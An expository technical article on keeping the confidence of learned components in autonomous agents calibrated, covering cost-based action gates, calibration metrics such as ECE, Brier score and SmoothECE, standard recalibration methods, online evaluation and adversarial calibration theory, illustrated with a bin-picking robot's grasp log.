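# Calibration of Learned Components in Autonomous Agents: Keeping Confidence Honest Under Online Learning

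## Why an agent needs calibrated confidence before it acts

An autonomous agent chooses actions one after another towards a goal, and its actions affect what it meets next. Examples include warehouse robots and language models that run searches or edit code. Many agents contain a learned predictor, a trained component that forecasts, for example, the next state of the world or the chance that a task will succeed. An action gate then compares the forecast's confidence with a threshold. Depending on the result, the agent acts, gathers more evidence, asks a person or hands the case over.

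The gate works as intended only if the predictor's confidence is accurate. A predictor is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its predictions come true, so about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence should be correct. It is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its observed success rate, as when a coding agent reports 90% confidence in its patches but half of them fail their tests.

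A robot that picks items out of bins can use a predictor to estimate, from a camera image, the chance that a planned grasp will hold. If the estimate is high enough, the robot lifts the item. Otherwise it defers by calling a worker. After each lift, the robot can record whether the item fell and use that outcome to adjust the predictor. This is online learning, which means updating a model, or a correction applied to its output, from each new outcome while the system is in use.

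### The threshold follows from the costs

Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of C, deferring always causes a loss of D, and a correct action causes no loss. If p is the true chance of success, the average loss from acting is (1 − p)C. Acting is therefore at least as good as deferring when (1 − p)C ≤ D, or equivalently when p ≥ 1 − D/C. If a dropped item takes ten minutes to clear up and a call takes one minute of a worker's time, then C = 10, D = 1 and the threshold is 0.9.

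The p in that derivation is the true chance, but the gate can use only the stated chance. To compare the two, the operators let the robot attempt 100 grasps regardless of confidence and log the results.

| Stated confidence | Grasps | Held | Success rate | Cost of lifting all | Cost of deferring all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 150 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 120 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 140 | 20 |

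The predictor is calibrated at 0.3 and 0.6 but overconfident by 20 points at 0.9, the only level at which the gate lets the robot lift. Only 35 of the 50 grasps at 0.9 held, so lifting lost 150 minutes. Had 45 held, lifting would have lost 50 minutes, the same as deferring. The deferred grasps lost another 50 minutes, bringing the gated robot's total to 200. A robot with no predictor that called a worker every time would have lost 100 minutes.

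Errors in confidence do harm here only when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8. Once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, whether it exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't affect the decision. Deferring would still have been right if the robot's 0.6 group had succeeded 40% or 80% of the time.

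The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read magnetic-ink characters on business documents such as cheques. In Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), the machine can reject a character and send it for rescanning or manual inspection. Under the 1970 version, it accepts the most probable reading if its probability is at least 1 − t, where t = (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c) and W_r, W_c and W_e are the losses for a rejection, a correct reading and an error. If the loss for a correct reading is zero, t is D/C.

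Chow also proved that errors, as a share of all cases, cannot exceed t times the share accepted. For the robot, which acts on half its cases with t = 0.1, that bound is 5 errors in 100. The log has 15, which doesn't contradict the proof because the proof assumes that the probabilities are the true ones. Chow recommended testing the model by comparing the trade-off between errors and rejections that its probabilities imply with the observed one, and revising the model if they disagree. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

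*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language-model agents that answer clinical questions by writing database queries. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses λ points, and withholding an answer that the database could have supplied scores 0. Withholding therefore scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a mistake scores 1 + λ less, so the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 1/(1 + λ). Penalties of 1, 4 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Because the rule is "only optimal for honest probabilities", Song and colleagues first recalibrate the confidence by passing it through a correction fitted to past outcomes, without retraining the predictor.

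With GPT-4o (a 2024 model) as the agent and a penalty of 1, their system cut the share of questions answered from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of the delivered answers from 54% to 69%. At a penalty of 9, the ungated agent averaged −3.02 points per question. Refusing everything would have scored +0.03, and the gated agent scored about the same by withholding nearly every answer. The robot's log supports the same policy when a drop wastes ten minutes, because none of its grasps are reliable enough to attempt.

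Applying the rule in practice raises two complications. The first is that p has to be the probability that the whole action is right. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers voice agents, which must judge whether a remark was addressed to them, who made it and what it was. Confidence of 0.95 in each of the three multiplies to about 0.86. If a correct action gains 1 and a clarifying question that always works reduces that gain by 0.3, acting without asking is justified only when an error loses about 1.1 or less.

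Many agents also have more than two options. *CATWAY* (2026) derives two thresholds for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Its worked example assigns penalties of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 4 for refusing a clear one. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear is above about 0.95, refuse it when that probability is below 0.4, and ask about it in between.

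### When a good ranking is enough

A gate also needs discrimination, and under some conditions it can work without calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence separates predictions that turn out right from those that turn out wrong, regardless of the numeric values used. The robot's predictor has some discrimination, since its success rate falls from 70% to 60% to 30% as stated confidence falls. An engineer who distrusts the confidence values can still use their order and choose a threshold by computing the total time lost on the log for each cut-off. If each dropped item loses only 3 minutes, lifting the 0.9 group and deferring the rest loses 95 minutes in total, compared with 100 for deferring everything and 101 for lifting the 0.6 group as well. The engineer can therefore find the best threshold without knowing that predictions made with 0.9 confidence succeed only 70% of the time.

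Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved the general result that three different aims lead to the same form of gate. A designer may want to minimise total cost, to act as often as possible under a cap on error, or to minimise error at a given acted-on share (the fraction of cases in which the gate lets the agent act, which many papers call coverage). A score that ranks cases correctly by risk, with a correctly set threshold, is enough to build this gate.

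For robots, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, recommend picking the threshold τ on validation data by minimising

J(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × (1 − Cov(τ)),

where Cov is the acted-on share and Risk the error rate among the cases acted on. This is the calculation on the robot's log, expressed per case. On EGO4D, a benchmark of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, acting only on the most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Swapping one confidence score for another changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Gaus and colleagues conclude that ranking matters more than calibration when the score's only job is to gate execution.

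Rabanser and Papernot (2025) reach a compatible result on recalibration in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Most standard corrections preserve the order of cases, so if the agent acts on the same share of them, the gate accepts much the same cases as before. Recalibration can still help a gate whose threshold is based on costs. Lowering the robot's 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't change the ranking, but it moves 50 grasps below the threshold and, at ten minutes a drop, saves 100 minutes.

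Calibration is also not enough without discrimination. The base rate, the overall share of cases in which the predicted event happens, is 59% in the log. A predictor that output 0.59 for every grasp would be perfectly calibrated, but the gate could not use it to select which grasps to attempt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out this limitation for constant predictors generally. *System Switch* (2026) measured the practical effect of weak discrimination in fast models that can pass decisions to a slower reasoning model. For the model with the most informative confidence, passing the least confident 30% of decisions to the slower model gave accuracy 15 points higher than passing a random 30%. Two other models were more accurate on their own, but choosing which decisions to pass by their confidence was no better than choosing at random.

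The argument for ranking holds only if the relation between score and success stays fixed. In the earlier case where a drop costs 3 minutes, dust on the camera might lower success in the three groups to 50%, 40% and 20%. The groups would keep their order, so a measure of ranking quality based only on that order would not detect the change. But lifting the 0.9 group would now cost 75 minutes, while deferring it would cost 50. A recalibration map fitted before the dust settled would be wrong in the same way, so calibrated probabilities don't by themselves protect against the change. Their advantage is that comparing them with observed success rates exposes it. They also make a change in costs easy to handle, since a new C or D requires only new arithmetic, not a new search for a threshold.

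### Three ways in which the relation moves

Dust on the lens is one way the environment can get noisier. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases the predictor meets in use and those used to train or calibrate it. The predictor hasn't changed, but a score of 0.9 now corresponds to a lower success rate.

The model can also change while the environment stays the same, because online learning keeps updating it. After an update, grasps that used to score 0.6 may score 0.9. A gate threshold chosen for the old scores is then stale, meaning that it was fitted to an earlier version of the model or an earlier environment.

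*ReDAct* (2026) shows how closely a confidence threshold can depend on the model it was tuned for. A small language model acts, and a large one takes over whenever the small one's uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The designers pick the threshold that comes closest to a target number of large-model calls per episode on a set of past episodes. This choice uses only the distribution of the small model's uncertainty values, so if an update shifts that distribution, the same threshold produces a different number of calls. *ReDAct* suggests adjusting the threshold until the average returns to the target, but that does not establish whether the right decisions are going to the large model.

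Finally, the agent's own choices change which cases and outcomes it sees. A robot that lifts the easy items first leaves itself a bin of awkward ones. When it calls a worker, it gets no evidence on whether its own grasp would have held. This is called censored feedback. The agent sees outcomes only for the actions it chooses, so its evidence about the others goes out of date. If the operators raise the threshold after a bad week and the robot stops lifting its 0.9 cases, the log gets no new outcomes at that level, and the operators can't use it to tell whether cleaning the lens helped.

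Lin and colleagues stress that each step an agent takes depends on its earlier outputs, so the steps are not independent draws from one source, as ordinary statistical methods often assume. In their counterexample, two steps both succeed if a single fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at each step, but multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the whole task, while the true chance of success is 0.5. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the true chance is zero.

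### Noise and ignorance

Low confidence can have two different causes. The first is irreducible noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. Some grasps on a wet bottle hold and others slip for reasons the camera image doesn't show, so no model working from that image could predict which will hold, however much data it had. The second is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. A package of a new shape may also get a low confidence, such as 0.5, but only because the predictor has seen few like it, and a few dozen attempts might fix that. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes the same distinction between rejecting a case because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it falls where training data were scarce.

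One way to separate noise from ignorance is to train several models and see whether they disagree. Entropy measures a forecast's uncertainty in bits. Lin and colleagues give the standard decomposition, in which the entropy of the averaged forecast equals the average entropy of the individual forecasts plus a term for disagreement between the models. If two models both give the wet bottle 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it noise. If one gives the new package 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but the individual forecasts have an entropy of only 0.47 bits each. The remaining 0.53 bits are ignorance. A gate that receives only the average forecast cannot distinguish the two cases. A single language model has only one set of weights, so there is no disagreement to measure and all the uncertainty counts as noise.

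A model's confidence does not reliably fall when it meets something unfamiliar. When Gaus and colleagues withheld a fifth of the activity classes from training on EGO4D, the model's average confidence was 0.738 on the withheld classes and 0.663 on the classes it had trained on. They suggest that the new activities shared visual and motion features with familiar ones, so the model confidently assigned them to the nearest known class. Even a confidence threshold carefully tuned on familiar activities would have accepted many of the unfamiliar ones.

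The two causes also call for different responses. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user what they meant, while a missing fact is a reason to look it up or defer. More attempts on the new package would improve the robot's predictor, but more attempts on the wet bottle would mostly produce more drops. The distinction between the causes is less sharp for an agent than for a fixed classifier, because an agent can act to get better observations. An unreliable tool's output counts as noise at the current step, but the agent can often query the tool again or check the answer against another source before the gating decision.

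## How calibration is measured

The robot's log records three levels of stated confidence and how many grasps held at each level, which is enough to calculate every standard calibration measure by hand.

A reliability diagram plots the observed success rate against the stated confidence. Calibrated predictions fall on the diagonal and overconfident ones fall below it. Of the three points from the log, those at confidence 0.3 and 0.6 are on the diagonal, and the one at 0.9 is below it, with a success rate of 0.7. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces these diagrams back to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920.

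The robot's predictor outputs only three values, but most predictors can output any number between 0 and 1 and seldom repeat one. Analysts therefore first sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, which can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a reader cannot tell whether a large gap comes from only a handful of cases.

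Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

For the log, ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes ECE as the calibration measure that scientific papers usually report, and recommends the largest gap in any bin (0.20 here) for users who mainly fear the worst case. Predictors that output a set of options need set coverage instead, the fraction of cases in which the set contains the right option.

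ECE does not depend on the gate's threshold, so it also counts errors that change no decision. If the 0.9 group were calibrated and the 0.3 group succeeded 80% of the time, the ECE would again be 0.10, but the miscalibration would waste none of the robot's time, compared with 100 minutes in the actual log.

### Discrimination and risk

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The log has 59 successes and 41 failures, which make 2,419 success-failure pairs. The success has higher confidence in 1,162 pairs, and 825 are tied. The AUROC is therefore 1,574.5 / 2,419, or about 0.65. Random guessing would give 0.5.

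A risk curve reflects how a gate works more closely than AUROC does. It plots the error rate among the cases acted on against the share acted on, starting with the most confident cases. The robot's error rate is 30% if it lifts only the 0.9 group (half of all cases), 34% if it adds the 0.6 group (80%), and 41% if it lifts everything. A designer who plans to act on half the cases can read the error rate at that point, whereas AUROC also counts comparisons between cases the gate would block.

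Small differences in AUROC may not matter to a gate that decides whether to act or defer. Gaus and colleagues compared seven confidence scores on EGO4D, with AUROCs from 0.647 to 0.673. When the share of cases acted on was held equal, six of the scores each led to the same decision as the seventh, the reference score, in about 98% or more of cases.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. At a confidence of 0.9, each grasp that holds adds 0.01 and each one that slips adds 0.81, so the 50 grasps in that group add 12.5. The 0.6 and 0.3 groups add 7.2 and 4.2. Dividing the total by the 100 grasps gives a Brier score of 0.239.

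When each bin contains a single confidence value, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and success rate: 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.020. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distances between each group's success rate and the base rate of 0.59: 0.5 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.29² = 0.023. Higher is better.
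- Uncertainty depends only on the base rate: 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242.

The next table compares the original forecasts with two alternatives. One lowers the 0.9 forecasts to 0.7 and keeps the rest unchanged, and the other forecasts 0.59 for every grasp. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, so lower is again better.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
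|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.239 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 lowered to 0.7 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.630 | 0.65 |
| Always 0.59 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.677 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast and the corrected one have equally good ECE, but their Brier scores differ because the constant forecast has no resolution. Lowering forecasts of 0.9 to 0.7 removes the reliability term from the Brier score. AUROC stays at 0.65 because it depends only on their ranking.

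The original predictor does only slightly better than the constant on the Brier score, and worse on the logarithmic score. Its overconfidence cancels nearly all the value of its ranking. The logarithmic score is harsher because the penalty for a failure at 0.9 confidence is 2.30. The penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1, so a single failure at 100% makes the average infinite.

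### Why some scores favour honest forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Suppose the forecaster believes that a grasp will hold with probability q and reports p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If an event has probability q and the agent reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the score is lowest at p = q. If q is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 0.9 gives 0.25. The expected logarithmic score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q, because its slope with respect to p, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only there and the curve bends upwards.

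Some plausible scores are not proper. With the absolute difference |outcome − p|, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so exaggerating improves the expected score. ECE isn't proper either, because a forecaster can ignore what it knows about each case, report the base rate every time and score close to zero.

The Brier score is also directly related to the action gate's losses. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1, and the loss from deferring varies so that the gate's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Brier score is then exactly twice the gate's average avoidable loss, which is its loss beyond that of a gate that knew each outcome in advance. For a robot with one known threshold, the relevant measure is the loss at that threshold, which may rank two predictors differently than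 the Brier score does.

### Where ECE goes wrong

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 24 of the 30 grasps at 0.6 had held, making that group underconfident by 20 points while the 0.9 group stays overconfident by 20. With a separate bin for each value, the ECE is 0.16. With two bins, split at 0.5, the 0.6 and 0.9 groups fall into the same bin, so their errors mostly cancel and the ECE is 0.04. Narrow bins avoid this cancellation but hold fewer cases, so their success rates are less certain. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies both sources of error.

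Language models make binning harder because they mostly report a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses, which left most of the scale nearly empty. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it reported 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it reported 100.

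One remedy is ECESweep, which uses as many bins as possible while the success rate still rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adopts this rule. But the choice of bins does not always change the conclusion. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins for models that label every pixel of an image, and the ranking of correction methods stayed stable.

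Small samples inflate ECE because observed success rates vary by chance and ECE counts every gap as positive. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor therefore usually scores above zero. With 50, 30 and 20 grasps at the robot's three levels, such a predictor would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average, half the value in the log. Ten times as many grasps would reduce that to about 0.02. The robot's overconfidence at 0.9 is too large to be chance, though. If the true success rate of those grasps were 90%, the probability of 35 or fewer successes in 50 would be under 1 in 10,000.

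When an event is rare, ECE can be small even if the predictor is poor. If one lift in 100 damages the item, a predictor that always puts the chance of damage at zero has an ECE of 0.01 and never gives a warning. A better predictor might put the chance at 0.8 on 1% of lifts and be right on only a fifth of those. That gap of 60 points would add only 0.006 to its ECE. Guo and colleagues saw a mild form of this on two datasets where ECE was below 1%. The models' error rates there were only 2% to 3%, so ECE was about as large relative to error as on the other datasets.

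The Brier score is also small for rare events, so analysts often report the percentage improvement over always forecasting the base rate. In the robot's log, correcting the 0.9 group raises this improvement from about 1% to 9%.

Pooling results from different agents can hide calibration errors that no choice of bins would reveal. If two robots both report 0.8 on every grasp, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 70%, each has an ECE of 0.10. Over equal numbers of grasps, their combined ECE is zero. Pooling can also inflate AUROC. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that, for five of them, stated confidence was either uninformative about correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence still differed reliably between models. If the more confident models were also more accurate, a pooled AUROC would suggest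 an ability to separate right from wrong answers that no individual model had. Pooling an agent's steps from easy and hard tasks creates the same risk.

In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they compared versions of a model saved during training. On a set of Jeopardy questions, confidence based on the probability that the model Marin 8B gave its own answer had an AUROC of 0.886, and a confidence estimator trained on the tested versions had an AUROC of 0.890. The gap was wider on the questions that one version answered correctly and another did not, where the AUROCs were 0.760 and 0.825 respectively. The results for the full set hid this gap because most questions had the same result in both versions.

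### Smooth calibration error

ECE without bins can also jump after a tiny change in the forecasts. Suppose half the items are dry boxes that always hold and half are wet bottles that always slip. A predictor that gives every item a 0.5 chance of holding has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives the boxes 0.501 and the bottles 0.499, its forecasts are slightly more informative, but its ECE rises to 0.499. With bins, the result depends on whether a bin edge lies at 0.5. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically where such jumps occur.

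Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE replaces the bins with a moving average. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between outcome and forecast, giving nearby forecasts more weight according to a bell curve of width σ. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages, weighted by how many forecasts lie nearby. Widening the curve never raises the result, so the result equals σ at exactly one width. That value is the SmoothECE, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a width.

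Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that SmoothECE always lies between d/2 and 2√d, where d, the distance to calibration, is roughly the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them calibrated. In the example of boxes and bottles, d is at most 0.001 and SmoothECE is about 0.02. On the robot's log, SmoothECE equals the ordinary ECE, 0.10, because all the miscalibration is in one direction. On the altered log, where ECE was 0.04 with two bins and 0.16 with three, SmoothECE is about 0.12. When a predictor can output only a few values, as the robot's can, Błasiok and Nakkiran consider it reasonable to use those values as the bins.

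Even with smoothing, SmoothECE measures only calibration, so the constant forecast of 0.59 scores zero on the log. Papers also use the name for different calculations. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another "smooth ECE" that smooths the outcomes instead of the differences and fixes the smoothing width at 0.01.

*V-ECE* (2026) trains a separate model to predict the success rate from the stated confidence. The model only has to predict correctly whether each stated confidence is too high or too low for the estimate of the ordinary absolute calibration error to be unbiased. It must be fitted on data not used for the evaluation.

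### The standard corrections

Four methods of recalibration are standard, and they differ in what they assume about the error.

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, by one number, T. For two outcomes, the logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The engineer chooses the T that minimises the logarithmic score on held-out data. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards an even split. The method assumes that all the logits have been inflated or shrunk by the same factor.

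Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. The added number can correct a general bias towards predicting success or failure, but the method assumes that the remaining error follows an S-shaped curve.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the confidences rank predictions correctly. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed success rate in its bin, so it assumes that one rate is appropriate for every prediction in the bin.

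Fitted to the robot's log, they give the following results:

| Correction | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | 0.3 becomes | ECE on the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (T ≈ 2.3) | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Platt scaling | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Histogram binning, one bin per value | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

Temperature scaling corrects the 0.9 group but worsens calibration for two groups that were already right. Histogram binning and isotonic regression have zeros in the last two rows because they copied the success rates from the same log, so only new grasps could test them. The two methods give different results when the confidence ranking is wrong. In the altered log, where the 0.6 group succeeded 80% of the time, histogram binning would assign 0.7 to the 0.9 group and 0.8 to the 0.6 group, reversing their order, while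 isotonic regression would assign 0.74 to both.

All four methods assume that future cases resemble those used for fitting. The flexible ones also need more data, because they estimate more numbers.

### From Guo and colleagues to current models

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017. They found that the deep image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older networks but much more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the small, older LeNet. Temperature scaling reduced the deeper network's ECE to 1.3%, histogram binning to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, a generalisation of Platt scaling that had more than 10,000 parameters here, overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

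Guo and colleagues' explanation was that a large network can keep lowering its training loss after it classifies nearly every training example correctly, simply by becoming more confident. In one run, the logarithmic score on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Greater depth and width, less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation (a technique that steadies training) were all associated with worse calibration, although they did not claim that these factors caused it.

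Newer image models can be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016.

A language model's calibration depends most on its stage of training. A base model, trained only to predict the next token, is often well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the confidence. Base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated by this measure. The proposed reason is that their training minimises the logarithmic score, which is proper. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions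 where it was 70% confident, lowering that confidence would reduce its loss, so training should already have made the change. Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument.

It applies only if the model can anticipate its answer before writing it. As predicted, calibration broke down when the models reasoned step by step before answering. It also broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct responses and does not optimise a proper score over text.

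*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to measure the effect of tuning on six open models. Tuning and the chat format together raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 62.8% to 69.1%, but also raised its ECE from 0.066 to 0.167 and its Brier score from 0.171 to 0.201. The average rise in ECE across the six models was 0.158. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

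Corrections fitted on familiar data can make calibration worse on other data. Hekler and colleagues applied their corrections to ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage at five levels of severity. For the EVA model, temperature scaling raised ECE above its uncorrected value by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth.

### Scoring a system that keeps learning

An operator can respond to such changes by refitting the correction, or retraining the predictor, after every outcome. This complicates measurement because analysts test a fixed model on data kept out of the fitting, but an online learner eventually uses every outcome. Each outcome is still new when it arrives, so the system should record its forecast, act, observe the outcome, score the forecast and only then update. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation.

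Updating a predictor on an outcome before scoring its forecast can make poor forecasts look perfect. Suppose grasps on a wet bottle hold at random half the time, and a predictor forecasts that each grasp will end as the last one did. Its forecasts are always 0 or 1 and wrong half the time, so its Brier score is about 0.5, twice the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. If the operator updates the predictor before scoring it, its forecast always matches the outcome, so its Brier score and ECE are both zero.

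Every fitted part of the system, including any correction or threshold, may depend only on outcomes from before the grasp it is used on. When an outcome arrives late, such as when a customer reports a damaged item a week after delivery, the operator should score the forecast stored at the time of the grasp. Rerunning the current model on the old image would produce a forecast that reflects an extra week of learning.

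An average over the whole history can still hide a change, because it pools different versions of the model, and their errors may cancel as the two robots' errors did. Scoring each recent stretch separately would reveal the errors, but each estimate would be noisier because it would use fewer grasps.

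## Forecasting against an adversary

The standard corrections rely on future cases resembling those used for fitting. Mathematicians have also studied how small an online forecaster can keep its calibration error without that assumption, on any sequence of outcomes. They treat forecasting as a game of T rounds. In each round, the forecaster states a probability that the next outcome will be 1 (the grasp holds) rather than 0 (it slips), an opponent picks the outcome, and then both choices become public. The robot has no such opponent in practice, but a bound that holds against one also holds when dust settles on the lens or when the robot's earlier choices leave it with the awkward items.

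This work starts from a definition that the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave in 1982. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when the stated chance is close to 30%, and likewise for every other value that keeps recurring. For a game of finite length, researchers add up the misses over all the values p that the forecaster used:

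calibration error = Σ |number of 1s when the forecast was p − p × number of forecasts of p|

In the robot's log, 35 of the grasps forecast at 0.9 held, when 45 should have. The forecasts at the other two levels match the observed frequencies, so the calibration error is 10. Dividing by the 100 rounds gives 0.10, which is the ECE with one bin per forecast value.

Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities all come from one coherent distribution must be certain that they will turn out to be calibrated, however bad the forecaster's record so far. He found this hard to accept, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. A forecaster that was calibrated on every possible sequence would resolve the conflict, but Dawid thought the existence of one "doubtful, although not impossible".

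### An opponent who knows the forecast

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated against every opponent. The opponent in his proof produces rain with a probability that differs from the forecast, whatever the forecast is. An even simpler opponent makes the outcome 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this example back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

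Against this opponent, every forecast differs from the outcome by at least one half. These errors can't cancel, because all the rounds with the same forecast have the same outcome. For example, the outcome after a forecast of 0.3 is always 1, so ten such forecasts add 10 × 0.7 = 7 to the calibration error. The total over T rounds is therefore at least T/2.

If the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, an opponent who knows the rule and the past outcomes can calculate the next forecast in advance, so the opponent doesn't have to move second for this to work.

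### Randomising the forecast

Foster and Vohra (1998) solved this problem in *Asymptotic Calibration* by letting the forecaster draw its forecast at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method, including the probabilities of the draw, and the whole history of the game, but it must commit to an outcome before it sees the result of the draw. They proved that under these rules the forecaster can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies if the game is long enough.

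*Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) gives an example of how randomising helps. Suppose that grasps forecast at 0.4 have held less often than forecast and grasps forecast at 0.6 have held more often, each by at least one grasp. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose which of the two values to announce next.

| Next outcome | Coin picks 0.4 | Coin picks 0.6 | Average change in error |
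|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Slips | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The expected error falls by 0.1 whichever outcome the opponent has picked. Foster and Hart, in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, call this forecast hedging and derive the known calibration results from it. The forecaster uses the new round only to offset errors in its record, without estimating the chance that this particular grasp will hold. A gate with a threshold between the two values may therefore lift one item and defer an identical one.

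### Where the classical rate comes from

How fast the error shrinks depends on a trade-off in the number of different forecasts. Suppose the forecaster uses only m evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Qiao and Valiant present an argument by the game theorist Sergiu Hart, who first assumes that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. The forecaster can then work out the true chance that the next outcome is 1, and it announces the nearest of its m values.

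This leaves two sources of error. Rounding moves each forecast by at most about 1/m, which adds up to about T/m over the game. Chance contributes the rest. Among n rounds with the same forecast, the number of 1s typically strays from its expected value by about √n. The total is largest when the rounds are spread evenly over the m values, and it is then m × √(T/m) = √(mT). Ignoring constants, the calibration error is

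√(mT) + T/m.

Using few values makes the rounding coarse, but using many leaves each value too few rounds for chance to average out. The two error terms are equal when the number of values is m = T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3).

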